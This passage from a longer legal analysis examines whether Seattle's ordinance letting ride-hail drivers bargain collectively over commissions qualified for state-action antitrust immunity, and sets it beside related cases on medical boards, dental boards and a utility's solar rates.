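| *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991) | Land use | City limits on new billboards | Yes |
| *FTC v. Phoebe Putney* (2013) | Purchases of hospitals by public authorities | Purchase of a competing hospital | No |

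*Southern Motor Carriers* was Seattle's best precedent. Mississippi had given a state commission power to set trucking rates, and the commission let truckers propose those rates jointly, though the statute did not mention joint proposals. The Supreme Court still found immunity because the state had clearly meant to replace price competition among truckers with regulation and did not have to describe the details. Lasnik quoted at length the Court's explanation that agencies exist to handle problems a legislature cannot foresee, and that requiring express authority for every step would make them much less useful.

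The federal agencies replied that Mississippi's statute covered the price in question and left open only how the commission would set it. Washington's statutes don't cover platform fees at all if "rates" means passenger fares. I think this is the right way to distinguish the two cases. The Seattle equivalent of *Southern Motor Carriers* would be an ordinance letting taxi companies jointly propose passenger fares for the city to approve.

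The agencies' preferred case was *Cantor*. Detroit Edison supplied customers with light bulbs without a separate charge and recovered the cost through its electricity rates, an arrangement a state commission had approved. A seller of bulbs sued, and the Supreme Court refused immunity because Michigan regulated electricity but had no policy on light bulbs. The parallel with Seattle is close, because the cost of the bulbs passed through a price the state regulated, just as a referral fee comes out of the passenger's fare. Recovering the cost that way did not make bulbs part of the electricity business. But the two transactions in Seattle, the ride and the referral, were harder to separate, because an Uber driver cannot carry Uber's passengers without paying Uber's fee, whereas a household can buy its bulbs elsewhere.

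The panel cited *Medic Air*, one of the Ninth Circuit's own decisions. A local plan had centralised the dispatch of emergency medical services, and the court refused to treat the plan as protecting anticompetitive conduct in the supply of air ambulances. The Chamber found the case useful because it separates dispatching vehicles from running them, which is roughly the line between what Uber sells and what drivers sell. Washington's lawyers objected that the dispatch plan was neutral towards competition, so the case could not show how to read a statute containing a state policy of displacing competition. The objection is sound. *Medic Air* supports the idea that dispatch and transport can be distinct markets, but gives little indication of which one Washington's legislature had in mind.

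*Goldfarb* is the weakest of the agencies' comparisons. Virginia regulated its lawyers extensively but had no policy of displacing price competition among them, so state-action immunity did not protect their fee schedule. Washington did have such a policy for hired transport, and the dispute was over which prices it covered.

In *Omni* the Supreme Court had upheld immunity for a city whose billboard ordinance made it hard for a newcomer to compete. It warned federal courts against turning antitrust suits into reviews of whether a city had followed state law correctly. Lasnik took this to mean he should read the city's authority broadly, even more broadly than a state court would when deciding whether the ordinance was lawful. The Chamber argued that a court should be lenient about whether a city made a mistake in exercising its power but strict about whether the state gave it a power to suppress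 competition, and that Lasnik had merged the two questions. *Omni* draws that distinction. The lenient standard would have helped Seattle against a claim that bargaining does nothing for road safety, but the Chamber avoided making that claim.

Everyone cited *Phoebe Putney*, the most recent of the six. Georgia had let local hospital authorities acquire hospitals, and one authority used that power to buy a competitor. The Supreme Court held that a general power to make acquisitions does not imply a power to make anticompetitive ones. Lasnik distinguished the case easily, since Georgia's law had no equivalent of Washington's antitrust clause. But the Court had also rejected a second argument, based on Georgia's controls on new hospitals. Those controls did restrict competition, but the Court said that authorising one kind of anticompetitive conduct does not show approval of other kinds that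 are "only tangentially related".

The second part is harder for Seattle. Washington plainly authorised cities to restrict competition over fares and entry. The case therefore depends on whether bargaining over referral fees is only tangentially related to those restrictions, and the word "tangentially" does not resolve that question.

### The states' objection

Other states also delegate regulation to cities, so they had reason to care about the answer. The New York Attorney General's *Brief for the States* (2017), which eleven other states and the District of Columbia joined, defended the ordinance before the Ninth Circuit ruled. It addressed the agencies' test by arguing that bargaining was an "inherent, logical, or ordinary" way to achieve safe and reliable transport.

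The states relied mainly on federal labour law. When Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act, it found that denying workers the right to bargain led to strikes that impaired the "efficiency, safety, or operation" of commerce. The states reasoned that drivers who closely resemble employees, with little control over their fares or passengers, could cause the same disruption. They concluded that a legislature that wanted stable transport should have foreseen that a city might let these drivers bargain.

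This makes bargaining a sensible way to achieve the state's aims, but it is less convincing as evidence that Washington's legislators foresaw bargaining. Congress had excluded independent contractors from the labour statute in 1947. As the Chamber pointed out, federal law would have displaced any attempt by Washington to regulate bargaining by drivers who were employees. A legislator in 1996 would have had little reason to connect a taxi statute with collective bargaining for either group.

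The New York brief also argued that the court should defer to Washington, whose attorney general had told the Ninth Circuit that the ordinance was within the powers the state had delegated. This argument deserves some weight, since immunity exists out of respect for states. The brief added that states more often appear in these cases to oppose immunity, as a group of them had in *Phoebe Putney*, and that when Wisconsin supported its city in *Hallie*, the city won. The Chamber replied that the attorney general had no special insight into what legislators had in mind decades earlier, and that no legislator had signed the brief.

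The states acknowledged that if courts read every delegation generously, a legislature could authorise cartels by accident, and would have to put disclaimers in ordinary statutes to prevent this. The Chamber made the same point more aggressively, arguing that a narrow rule protects states from their own cities.

After the ruling, Washington led a second group in asking the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. The Washington Attorney General's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the States* (2018), quoted earlier, argued that the panel demanded too much detail, because legislatures would have to specify "every way a municipality might reasonably exercise" its powers, including ways nobody had yet thought of. The states also argued that the panel should have asked whether displacing competition was a logical result of the authority Washington gave.

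The complaint about detail is only partly fair. The Chamber argued that the legislature had to authorise anticompetitive regulation, by whatever method, of the market in which drivers deal with referral companies. It never argued that the statute had to mention collective bargaining. A short provision letting cities "control the fees that dispatchers charge drivers" would have met the Chamber's demand without mentioning unions or apps. The states were on firmer ground in saying that the result depends on how narrowly a court defines the field, because Washington has a very clear policy on hired transport but none on referral fees.

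The Supreme Court has not given judges a method for choosing between those levels of generality. It has said that states need not describe their policies in detail, but also that judges should resolve doubts against immunity. The second instruction is more recent and favours the Chamber in a close case.

The Ninth Circuit's *Order* records that the panel unanimously denied reconsideration and that no judge on the full court asked for a vote on rehearing the case. The order came on 14 September 2018, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2018).

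### "Calculated and collected"

Seattle's best textual argument rests on the third power, which covers how rates are "calculated and collected" as well as the rates themselves. The federal agencies dismissed these words in one sentence, saying they concern only service to customers. The states objected that the panel had considered the rate charged to passengers but not the rest of the clause.

The statutory wording fits Uber's business rather well. Its app took the commission out of the fare before paying the driver, so the deduction was a step in collecting the fare. The ordinance required bargaining over payments "made by, or withheld from" the company, which can be read as describing the same step.

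The word "rates" appears twice in the statutory clause and has to mean the same thing both times. The first time, it means the rates charged for providing transport. The taxi version gives fare zones as an example of how to calculate rates, and zones determine what a passenger owes. The clause would let Seattle require a meter, ban surge pricing or insist that the app show passengers the full price in advance. On a $20 ride from which Uber takes $5, it might even let the city make Uber give the driver the whole $20 and bill the driver separately for the $5. That would change how Uber collected its fee, but not the amount.

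The statutory text supports the panel's distinction, but Uber set both the fare and the commission, and it is hard to regulate one sensibly while ignoring the other. If drivers bargained the commission down to 20 percent, Uber could keep its $5 by raising the fare to $25, if passengers would pay it. A city that actually controlled fares could block that increase, but it would then in effect be deciding whether Uber or its passengers paid for the drivers' gain.

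Washington's *RCW 81.72.240* (2011) requires a city that sets taxi fares to adjust them for changes in "industry-wide costs", including the cost of industrial insurance. If every taxi dispatcher raised its fees to drivers, a driver could plausibly use this rule to ask for higher fares. Seattle would therefore have to consider dispatch fees when setting fares, whether or not it could control those fees.

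This undermines any claim that fares and drivers' costs are unrelated, but it also treats those costs as imposed on the industry from outside, with the city responding by changing the fare. The same provision requires businesses that lease taxis to drivers to make reasonable efforts to train them in safety and monitor their compliance. The legislature expressly regulated the relationship between companies and their drivers for safety, but did not regulate what drivers pay for the lease.

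The panel probably read the statutes correctly, given how strict the Supreme Court had become by 2013. The separation between fares and fees comes partly from Uber's contracts, which treat the driver as a customer. A legislature could sensibly have regulated the two together, but Washington's had not clearly done so. This lack of clear authorisation would have mattered much less if Seattle had capped the commission itself, since under *Fisher* a unilateral price cap needs no immunity from section 1. Seattle needed the state's clear permission because it had left drivers and companies to negotiate the commission.

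## Whether a city can supervise private price bargaining in place of the state

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that Seattle's ordinance also failed the other condition for state-action immunity, active supervision, so it would not have been immune even if state law had plainly allowed bargaining over ride-referral fees. The bargaining needed supervision because drivers and companies, rather than the city, would set the price. The panel found no active supervision because Washington State played no part in overseeing the bargaining. The city's finance director would have reviewed every agreement, but the panel held that a city official's review does not count as active supervision.

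Judge Lasnik held that the bargaining had to be supervised, but that the city could do this in place of the state. Fourteen states took the same view when they asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its contrary ruling.

### Who chose the price

Under *Fisher*, the rent-control case, a restraint is unilateral if the government alone sets its terms and hybrid if private parties fill them in. A hypothetical cut in Uber's Seattle commission from 20 to 15 percent could happen in several ways.

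| How the commission falls | Who picks the figure | Kind of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| The council caps commissions at 15 percent | The council | Unilateral |
| A city board hears from Uber and its drivers, then sets 15 percent | The board | Unilateral |
| Uber and its drivers agree on 15 percent, and the finance director approves | Uber and its drivers | Hybrid |

The driver gains the same 74 cents on a $14.79 trip in each case. The law treats the cases differently because a council or city board is supposed to weigh the interests of everyone affected, including passengers, while drivers and Uber each bargain for themselves. Seattle's scheme left it to the director to represent passengers' interests, but the director would see the deal only after the two sides or an arbitrator had written it.

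Seattle relied on *Hallie*, which excuses a city from state supervision when the city itself restrains competition. Lasnik accepted this argument for the council's passing of the ordinance, but not for the bargaining that would follow. He then found the bargaining properly supervised, so he did not have to consider the city's separate argument that the whole scheme was unilateral.

On rehearing, the State of Washington and its allies similarly argued that the ordinance did not let private parties set prices, because the final decision belonged to the director, who reports to elected officials. They added that the Chamber was challenging a city law, not an agreement among drivers.

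The director could reject an agreement but could not set the price. If Uber and the drivers agreed on 15 percent and the director thought 17 percent would serve passengers better, the director could only send the agreement back with that advice. It also does not help the city much that the Chamber sued over the law itself. The distributor in *Midcal* also challenged the government's pricing scheme, not a deal among its competitors, and the Supreme Court still considered what the scheme allowed private firms to do.

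### One sentence in a footnote

The panel based its textual argument on footnote 10 of *Hallie*. After excusing cities from supervision, the Supreme Court added that "active state supervision must be shown" where there is "state or municipal regulation by a private party". The sentence covers municipal regulation but still requires state supervision. If a city's oversight were enough, the word "state" would be misleading. The Court had also described the requirement in *Midcal* as supervision "by the State itself".

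This is a reasonable reading, but a footnote is a weak basis for the rule. *Hallie* concerned a city's own sewage service, so the Court did not have to decide who should supervise a private party. Judges also use "state" loosely in this field, as in the term "state-action immunity" for a doctrine that often protects cities.

The word "by" in the footnote also caused difficulty, because regulation *by* a private party suggests a private body that exercises public power, such as a trade association that licenses its own competitors. The states said this was not happening in Seattle. In *Michigan Paytel Joint Venture v. City of Detroit* (2002), a case about pay telephones in police cells, the Sixth Circuit quoted the footnote with "of" in place of "by", which would extend it to any private party that a city regulates.

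Seattle's ordinance probably falls within even the narrower wording. In the earlier example, the signatures of 5,001 drivers let a representative negotiate for 15,000, including thousands who had never signed and 5,000 who had no vote. Private parties would then write a contract that binds competing businesses without their consent, which is close to regulation.

### The argument from sovereignty

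A city is not sovereign, so its immunity from antitrust law has to come from the state. Seattle wanted to use authority granted by the legislature, delegate part of it to drivers and companies, and review the results itself. No state official would have reviewed a commission and decided that it was consistent with Washington's policy.

The Supreme Court's 2015 decision on North Carolina's dental board describes supervision as a way to make states "accept political accountability" for the anticompetitive conduct they permit. That is why it might matter whether the state or a city supervises. If fares rose after a driver agreement, passengers could blame Seattle's finance director or city council, but Washington's legislators could fairly answer that they had only passed a law about for-hire vehicles in 1996.

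Some of those passengers, such as commuters from the suburbs, would also have paid the fare without being able to vote for the Seattle council that oversees the director. In *Hallie*, the Court relied on the clear articulation requirement to stop a city favouring its own residents, at least when the city was acting for itself.

That creates a problem for the panel. Private parties need supervision mainly because they look after their own interests, and a city official with no stake in fares can catch self-dealing about as well as a state official can. The remaining danger is local bias. If a clear state statute guards against that bias when a city runs a sewage plant, it presumably also does so when a city reviews a contract.

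Accountability is a better reason for requiring the state to supervise, but it is strongest when the statute is vague, and a vague statute fails the first condition anyway, as Washington's did. If a legislature had expressly allowed cities to approve agreements between drivers and dispatchers on referral fees, it would already have accepted responsibility for the bargaining. The panel's rule would still require a court to strike down a city programme under that statute unless a state official reviewed the agreements.

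The panel can correctly reply that a legislature that approves bargaining in general has not approved any particular price, and that supervision is meant to examine the particular price. But this shows only that someone must examine each price. The case for requiring a state official to do it rests more on the Court's wording and on the idea that a city cannot speak for the state than on any practical weakness in city review.

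### Lasnik's case for city supervision

In April 2017, Judge Lasnik doubted that the supervision was adequate. By August, in *Chamber of Commerce v. City of Seattle* (2017) in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, he had concluded that the "state supervision" requirement was misnamed. He wrote that when a city's regulation lets private parties restrain competition, the city must supervise them, but the state need not.

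He cited two precedents. The first, *Southern Motor Carriers*, concerned truckers' joint rate proposals. It gives him little support, because the regulators there were state commissions and the federal government had conceded that their supervision was adequate. The second, *Tom Hudson v. City of Chula Vista* (1984), is much closer to Seattle's scheme, because the Ninth Circuit accepted a city's review and approval of rates that a private party had proposed. But that decision came a year before the Supreme Court's footnote in *Hallie*.

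Lasnik argued more generally that allowing only state officials to supervise would "eviscerate *Parker*". Seattle apparently had no power to make a state official do the director's job. Under such a rule, a city with the legislature's clear permission to displace competition would be unable to use it, because the city could not appoint the required supervisor.

That overstates the damage. Under the panel's rule, a city with state authority can still set fares, limit taxi licences or grant one company a monopoly, because the city itself is restraining competition. It loses only the option of letting competitors agree on terms subject to its approval. A legislature that wants cities to have that option can assign the review to a state agency. Lasnik also warned that the rule would stop non-sovereign agencies from regulating. That fear seems misplaced for state agencies, since review by state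 officials is what immunity requires under the leading Supreme Court cases.

The states were more worried about the cost. They said they might have to create new state bodies to supervise programmes they had deliberately left to cities. A state with many local programmes could end up paying two sets of officials to read the same contracts.

Under the panel's rule, the need for state supervision also depends on the form of the city's action. The Chamber had accepted that Washington's statutes could authorise an agreement on passenger fares. Suppose Seattle's taxi companies jointly propose a fare of $3 a mile. The rule requires a state supervisor if the city merely approves their agreement, but not if the council holds the same hearing, reads the same evidence and enacts $3 a mile as its own fare. The best defence of this distinction is that a council enacting a fare can change $3 to $2.80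 and must answer to voters for the fare it sets.

### What an active supervisor must do

The panel did not decide whether the director's review would have been good enough if a state official had done it. The Supreme Court's cases on active supervision make the standard fairly clear.

In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), a surgeon in Oregon accused competing doctors of using a hospital's peer-review process to drive him out. Oregon encouraged peer review and could check that hospitals had procedures for it, but no state official reviewed the resulting decisions. The Court refused immunity, saying officials must "have and exercise power to review particular anticompetitive acts of private parties" and must reject those that conflict with state policy.

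In *Federal Trade Commission v. Ticor Title Insurance Company* (1992), state officials had enough power but did not use it. Title insurers jointly filed their charges for searching property records, and the charges took effect unless state regulators objected. Regulators in Wisconsin and Montana at most checked the arithmetic, and they did not check some filings at all. The Court held that the "mere potential for state supervision" could not replace an actual decision by the state.

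*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) turned on who controlled a public body. Practising dentists held most of the seats on the board, which told people who were not dentists to stop selling teeth-whitening services. No independent state official had reviewed that decision, and the Court refused immunity even though the board was formally a state agency. The opinion also gathered the requirements for supervision into a list:

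- The supervisor must review the substance of the private decision, not only the procedure behind it.
- The supervisor must have power to veto or modify the decision.
- The supervisor must actually decide, since an unused power is not enough.
- The supervisor must not be an active participant in the market.

The Court added that officials do not have to be involved in a business's daily operations, and that how much review is adequate depends on the circumstances.

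The text of the Seattle ordinance met the Court's supervision requirements quite well. The city's finance director had to judge the substance of each agreement and explain the decision in writing. Agreements needed the director's approval to take effect, whereas the title insurers' charges had taken effect when regulators did not object. The director was not a participant in the ride-hail or taxi market. The director could veto an agreement but not rewrite it, which was enough because the Court requires a power to either veto or modify.

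Lasnik called the director's role at least as substantial as the state's in *Parker*, where he said California had merely adopted and enforced what the raisin growers proposed. This understates the role of the raisin commission, which could change the growers' draft. The comparison still favours Seattle to some extent, because the director could withdraw approval from an agreement that no longer served the ordinance's goals.

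It was unclear whether the director would use these powers properly. In a serious review of the agreement to cut Uber's commission from 20 to 15 percent, the director might collect data on how many experienced drivers quit each year, estimate how many would stay for another 74 cents on a typical trip, and ask whether Uber would raise its fares to recover the money. The director would then explain why 15 percent was better for passengers than 18. Such a review would be very hard to dismiss as a "gauzy cloak" over private price-fixing.

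But the director might have confirmed that both sides had signed, repeated the council's finding that better-paid drivers are safer, and approved the agreement. Even with a written explanation, that review would closely resemble the one in which regulators checked the title insurers' arithmetic. The ordinance's wording allows either kind of review. The courts blocked the ordinance before any union had shown majority support, so the director never made a decision that could be examined.

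The Supreme Court asks whether officials exercise their power to supervise, so a court that accepted city supervision would have had no record to judge before the programme started. Lasnik relied instead on the duties the ordinance placed on the director. That seems fair to a city whose law is challenged before it takes effect, provided that drivers and companies could still lose their immunity later if the director approved agreements without reading them.

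### The claimed conflict with other courts

The fourteen states told the Ninth Circuit that every other federal appeals court to consider the question had taken a different approach, citing decisions of the First, Second, Sixth and Eighth Circuits. Of those four, only the First Circuit clearly adopted the rule Seattle needed.

The First Circuit's *Tri-state Rubbish, Inc. v. Waste Management, Inc.* (1993) arose in Maine, where twelve municipalities formed a company to burn waste for electricity. They required everyone collecting waste within their borders to deliver it to the company, at $75 a ton. Until the incinerator was ready, the company paid two private firms $66 a ton to take and dispose of the waste. Waste Management, a large national hauler, bought both firms. Tri-State, a smaller hauler, complained that the payments let Waste Management undercut it.

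The court said that a municipality may supervise private parties where state legislation authorises or implies such supervision. It borrowed an example from a leading antitrust treatise, which calls it implausible that a city could regulate taxi rates only if a state agency also supervised the taxi operators. The example helps Seattle only if the operators choose the rates and the city approves them, because a city that sets taxi rates itself needs no supervisor under *Hallie*.

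The rest of the decision is less helpful to Seattle. The court held that the municipal company's fees needed no supervision because the company had chosen them itself. On the evidence it had, the court refused immunity for the prices Waste Management charged its own customers, because nobody had shown that any public body controlled them. It sent that part of the case back to the trial judge. The court stated its view on city supervision plainly, but that view did not decide any of the claims.

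The Sixth Circuit had taken the same position sixteen years before the Ninth Circuit. In that case, a losing bidder for Detroit's police telephone contract alleged that the city had rigged the process for Ameritech, a large telephone company. The court said that municipal oversight cannot satisfy the supervision requirement. In a footnote, it acknowledged that the First Circuit disagreed but declined to follow that court until the Supreme Court settled the question.

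The appeals court's position dates from a dispute over a non-profit corporation that decided which building projects could seek bond financing from the village of Ottawa. The judges first told the trial court to determine whether the village had supervised the corporation. After *Hallie*, they corrected the instruction to ask whether the state had supervised it.

The Sixth Circuit also held that a private party needs no supervision if the city was the "effective decision maker". Detroit passed this test because its own council had awarded the contract, and Ameritech had at most influenced the choice. The states used the same phrase to describe Seattle's director, which is defensible because no agreement could take effect without the director's approval. But the Sixth Circuit treats the private party as the effective decision maker when a city has delegated the decision to it, and Seattle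 had let private parties write the price terms. Seattle would probably have lost in the Sixth Circuit too.

In *Gold Cross Ambulance & Transfer v. City of Kansas City* (1983), the Eighth Circuit considered a city that had given one operator all of its ambulance work. Missouri law let cities contract with "one or more" operators and fix the charges. Two excluded companies sued, and the court held that the city did not need state supervision. It reasoned that city officials answer to voters and that making the state supervise them would duplicate work and weaken local government.

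The Supreme Court adopted the same rule for cities in *Hallie* two years later, and the Ninth Circuit did not question it. In the Kansas City case, the city had created the monopoly itself, and no competitors were negotiating a price for it to approve. The Eighth Circuit explained that supervision exists to control private decision-makers. The states also quoted the Eighth Circuit's remark, originally from Justice Rehnquist's dissent in the Boulder cable television case, that it would be "rather odd" for a state to enforce city ordinances.

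The Second Circuit's 2003 decision is harder to classify. A New York village would not let anyone occupy a building without an electrical certificate from one private inspection body, and a competing inspector sued. The court said that the inspection body needed active supervision, which it described as supervision by the village. It sent the case back to the trial court to determine how closely the village had controlled the inspections, and warned that the power to replace the inspectors would probably not be enough by itself. The court therefore assumed that a village can be the supervisor, but it did not explain why the word "state" in the *Hallie* footnote, which it had quoted, should include a village.

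The Second Circuit also left open whether a failure to supervise removes immunity from only the private party or from the local government as well. This mattered in Seattle because the Chamber had sued the city and no driver was a defendant. The Ninth Circuit in effect decided that the city also loses immunity, at least when someone sues to stop it from enforcing the law.

| Decision | Who made the disputed choice | Can a city supervise in place of the state? |
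|---|---|---|
| *Gold Cross Ambulance & Transfer v. City of Kansas City* | The city | The question did not arise |
| First Circuit, 1993 | A municipal company for some fees, a private hauler for its own prices | Yes, if state law authorises or implies it |
| Sixth Circuit, 2002 | The city | No |
| Second Circuit, 2003 | A private inspection body | The court assumed so |
| U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, 2018 | Drivers and companies, subject to city approval | No |

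The appeals courts did disagree, but the split was older and more even than the states suggested. In 1993 the First Circuit thought the Ninth Circuit agreed with it, because of *Tom Hudson*. The Seattle ruling put the Ninth Circuit on the other side. The states could therefore have made a better complaint, that the panel had taken a position that another appeals court thought the Ninth Circuit had rejected.

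The Ninth Circuit still denied rehearing in September 2018, and no judge requested a vote. The one-page order, *Chamber of Commerce v. City of Seattle* (2018), gives no reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges doubted that the conflict existed or simply thought the panel was right.

The denial left the ruling binding on federal trial courts in nine western states, including California. A city there that needs immunity to let competitors negotiate a price must have a state official review that price, no matter how carefully city officials would review it. Under the First Circuit's approach, a city in Maine could review the price itself if state law provided for it.

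## Whether laws older than a technology can shield its regulation

Washington passed its taxi statutes in 1984 and its law on other hired cars in 1996, years before Uber or Lyft existed. The Ninth Circuit panel mentioned this when it denied Seattle immunity in 2018, but added that the timing alone did not decide the case. The timing still matters outside Seattle because regulators facing a new technology often have only old statutes to rely on. If courts refused immunity whenever a market was younger than the statute, a state would have to pass a new law for each new kind of business before a city or agency could restrict competition in it.

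### What legislators would have had to foresee

Judge Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington had worried about that result when he dismissed the Chamber's suit in August 2017. The companies had argued that the Sherman Act barred Seattle's ordinance until the state clearly adopted a policy of letting cities restrict competition among technology companies. Lasnik replied that such a rule "would require prescience on the part of the state legislature" and would leave cities unable to deal with new problems in hired transport as they arose.

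Lasnik had also rejected the companies' claim that they only supplied technology. He thought that using apps instead of telephones did not take them out of the transport business, and he cited a 2015 ruling by Chen, a federal trial judge in California. Chen had pointed out that Uber marketed itself as "Everyone's Private Driver".

This is a good answer to the simplest version of the argument from novelty, because a 1996 power to control what passengers pay covers a fare calculated by a phone as well as one calculated by a meter. But the answer does not help Seattle with the referral fee, because the panel objected that the statutes dealt with fares and not with what drivers pay companies for referrals.

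That objection had little to do with apps. Seattle's ordinance also covered taxi dispatchers, which were already familiar in 1984, and the statutes did not mention the fees dispatchers charged drivers either. If the council had given bargaining rights only to taxi drivers who got their jobs by telephone, the panel's reasoning would presumably have led to the same result. To fill this gap, legislators needed to foresee only that drivers would pay someone to find them passengers, which some drivers were already doing.

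Lasnik's objection is stronger when a technology creates a new kind of transaction. Then even careful legislators may leave a gap, and a city has to go back to them for authority. Washington's legislature did return to the subject in 2015, the year Seattle passed its ordinance, when it made companies such as Uber and Lyft primarily responsible for insuring their drivers' cars during app-based trips.

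The companies first raised this insurance law at the hearing before Lasnik, who thought it changed nothing. The law allowed for the possibility that a driver already had the necessary cover under the older for-hire chapter, and nothing in it suggested that the companies were outside that chapter. A legislative staff summary was ambiguous, but Lasnik gave it no weight because it was not part of the law.

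Lasnik was probably right that the insurance law left the older statutes as they were, but that law weakens his point about prescience. By the end of 2015 Washington's legislators knew what Uber was and had passed a law about its insurance that did not settle what it could charge drivers. Seattle could have asked them for authority over that charge. They might have taken years to respond, which is a real drawback of the panel's approach. They might also have refused, in which case it would be hard to describe bargaining over the charge as the state's policy.

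### Boards that regulate their competitors

In Texas and Georgia, regulators wrote new rules that dealt directly with a new technology, and they still failed to get antitrust suits dismissed.

Teladoc sells medical consultations by telephone, usually to people whose employers pay a subscription. A patient registers, supplies a medical history and asks for a call. A doctor reads the records, calls the patient and can prescribe some drugs. Under a 2003 Texas Medical Board rule, a doctor could prescribe a dangerous drug only after diagnosing the patient through accepted practices "such as" taking a history and doing a physical examination. In June 2011 the board wrote to Teladoc that this rule required a face-to-face examination.

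A Texas appeals court disagreed in December 2014. It held that the board had in effect replaced "such as" with "including", and so had amended the rule without following the required procedure. The board then issued an emergency rule requiring a face-to-face visit, and Teladoc got a state court to block that too. In April 2015 the board adopted a permanent rule through the full procedure. According to Teladoc, the rule required a face-to-face visit before any prescription, whether or not the visit was medically necessary.

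Teladoc and two doctors sued fourteen members of the Texas Medical Board under federal antitrust law. On 14 December 2015, the day Seattle's council passed its ordinance, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas refused to dismiss the case, *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board*. The court held that the board had to prove its immunity. Both sides agreed that this required active supervision, because the board consisted largely of people working in the market.

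The board argued that the state's courts and legislature supervised it. Texas courts could strike down a rule that went beyond the board's statutory powers, but they could not judge whether the rule was good policy or rewrite it. Legislative committees could send the board a statement supporting or opposing a proposed rule, but could not block it. The legislature also occasionally held a "sunset review" to decide whether the board should continue to exist. The last one had been in 2005 and the next was due in 2017, so no review had considered the rules in dispute.

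None of this met the Supreme Court's standard for active supervision. The court therefore did not need to ask whether Texas had clearly authorised the rules, and the age of the medical practice statutes played no part in its reasoning.

Georgia did have a supervisor with enough power. SmileDirectClub sells clear teeth aligners by post. Technicians in its shops scan customers' teeth, and a Georgia-licensed dentist working elsewhere reviews a model made from the scan and decides whether to prescribe aligners. In January 2018 the Georgia Board of Dentistry, most of whose members were practising dentists, voted to require a dentist to be in the building during such scans. The rule would have removed much of the saving from SmileDirect's method.

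State law required the governor to review the board's rules and allowed him to approve, send back, modify or reverse them. That is more power than Seattle's finance director had. In April 2018 Governor Nathan Deal signed a "Certification of Active Supervision" approving the new rule. He reasoned that Georgia law let the board make rules about dental assistants, so the rule was within the board's authority "as granted by clearly articulated state policy".

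SmileDirect sued, and the trial court let its antitrust claim against the board's members proceed. A panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, agreed in *SmileDirectClub, LLC v. Battle* (2020). The certificate suggested that the governor had checked whether the board had power to make the rule, but not whether the rule was a good idea. The panel considered this the mere potential for supervision, as with the title insurers whose filings regulators had barely read. It added that the board members could still produce evidence that the governor had considered the merits.

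The board members also argued that the rule was the governor's own act and so needed no supervision. The panel assumed that a governor might sometimes count as the sovereign state, a point the Supreme Court has not decided. But it held that the governor's power to make the rule his own did not show that he had done so. Otherwise a board could avoid the supervision requirement with less evidence than it would need to meet it.

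The panel's reading of the certificate seems fair. The document used the language of both conditions for immunity but contained nothing about patients, prices or the safety of scans. A page explaining why a dentist needed to be present might have been enough, even though the governor's office has no special knowledge of orthodontics.

SmileDirect's dispute in California was over regulators' alleged conduct, not a new rule. The company and Jeffrey Sulitzer, the dentist who owned its only affiliated practice in the state, alleged that members and staff of California's dental board were trying to drive them out of business through unfounded investigations, coordinated raids and false statements. Eight of the board's fifteen members had to be practising dentists, and several had practices within a few blocks of SmileDirect's shops.

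The trial judge rejected the defendants' claim to state-action immunity but later dismissed the suit because he thought the complaint described only an agreement consistent with the board's purpose. He reasoned that regulators are expected to investigate the people they regulate. The Ninth Circuit partly reversed in *Jeffrey Sulitzer v. Joseph Tippins* (2022), holding that this reasoning in effect gave the defendants immunity without making them meet its conditions. The antitrust claim could continue against the dentists on the board, but not against five defendants whom the complaint connected to the alleged scheme only through their seats on the board.

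Judge Margaret McKeown writes sympathetically about new business models. Her opinion begins with spectacles and hearing aids, which became cheaper and easier to buy despite resistance from established sellers. But the ruling depends on the dentists' alleged motive for acting together against a competitor, so a conventional orthodontist who undercut the board's members could have brought the same claim.

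### A utility and its solar customers

The Arizona case is closer to Seattle's because it concerned how far a public body's power over prices extended. The Salt River Project, a power district near Phoenix, is a political subdivision of the state and the only supplier of conventional electricity in its area. Its new rates imposed a large extra charge on customers who generated some of their own power. SolarCity, which sold and leased rooftop panels, alleged that solar retailers in the area then received 96 percent fewer applications for new systems.

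SolarCity sued under antitrust provisions including section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation even without an agreement between competitors. The district argued that it was immune because Arizona had authorised it to set prices. According to the Ninth Circuit's account in *SolarCity v. Salt River Project* (2017), the trial court declined to dismiss the case because it was uncertain about the details of the district's state-law authority and its business.

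The trial court also refused to let the district appeal early. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tells Supreme Court*, which summarizes the institute's brief supporting SolarCity on the appeal question, explains that the court did not think the immunity issue raised a close question of law. A judge can think the legal test is settled and still need to know more about what Arizona allowed the district to do.

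These rulings did not settle the immunity question, but the Seattle panel's approach suggests how the argument would go. A court would first ask whether Arizona had authorised the district to displace competition from rooftop panels. The district would have a better case than Seattle because it was setting its own charge to its own customers, which a power to set electricity prices would ordinarily cover. Seattle had to extend a power over passengers' fares to payments between drivers and ride-hail companies. SolarCity could answer with *Phoebe Putney*, the hospital case, because a utility can use a general power to charge for electricity without penalising customers who buy less of it.

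The technology's age would matter to this argument only as evidence of what legislators intended. If Arizona's legislators had never heard of rooftop panels when they authorised the district to set prices, they probably had no view about protecting it from competition from panels. But they could have intended to protect it from any competing source of power, and a broad enough statute could show that intention without mentioning panels.

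### Why so few appeals reach the question of authorisation

The Ninth Circuit never considered whether the Salt River Project was immune, because it found it had no jurisdiction over the appeal. A party usually has to wait for a trial court's final decision before appealing. Courts make an exception for some immunities, such as a state's immunity from being sued at all, because a trial would destroy the protection even if the defendant later won.

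The court held that state-action immunity, despite its name, is a defence to liability rather than an immunity from suit. In *Parker*, the Supreme Court interpreted the Sherman Act. It did not hold that states have a right to avoid trial, or even that Congress could not apply the Act to them. A defendant who loses at trial can still raise the defence on appeal. The Supreme Court agreed to review this ruling in December 2017, as the legal news site Jurist reported in *Supreme Court agrees to hear case on scope of collateral-order doctrine* (2017), but it never decided the case.

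The Eleventh Circuit had long taken the opposite view, so a panel could hear the Georgia dentists' appeal in 2020. Judge Adalberto Jordan agreed with the panel's result but wrote separately that the court's precedents on early appeals were mistaken. The full court then reheard the case and, in a unanimous opinion by Jordan, dismissed the appeal for lack of jurisdiction (*SmileDirectClub, LLC v. Battle*, 2021). The panel's analysis of the governor's certificate is therefore not binding, but the trial court's refusal to dismiss the antitrust claim stood.

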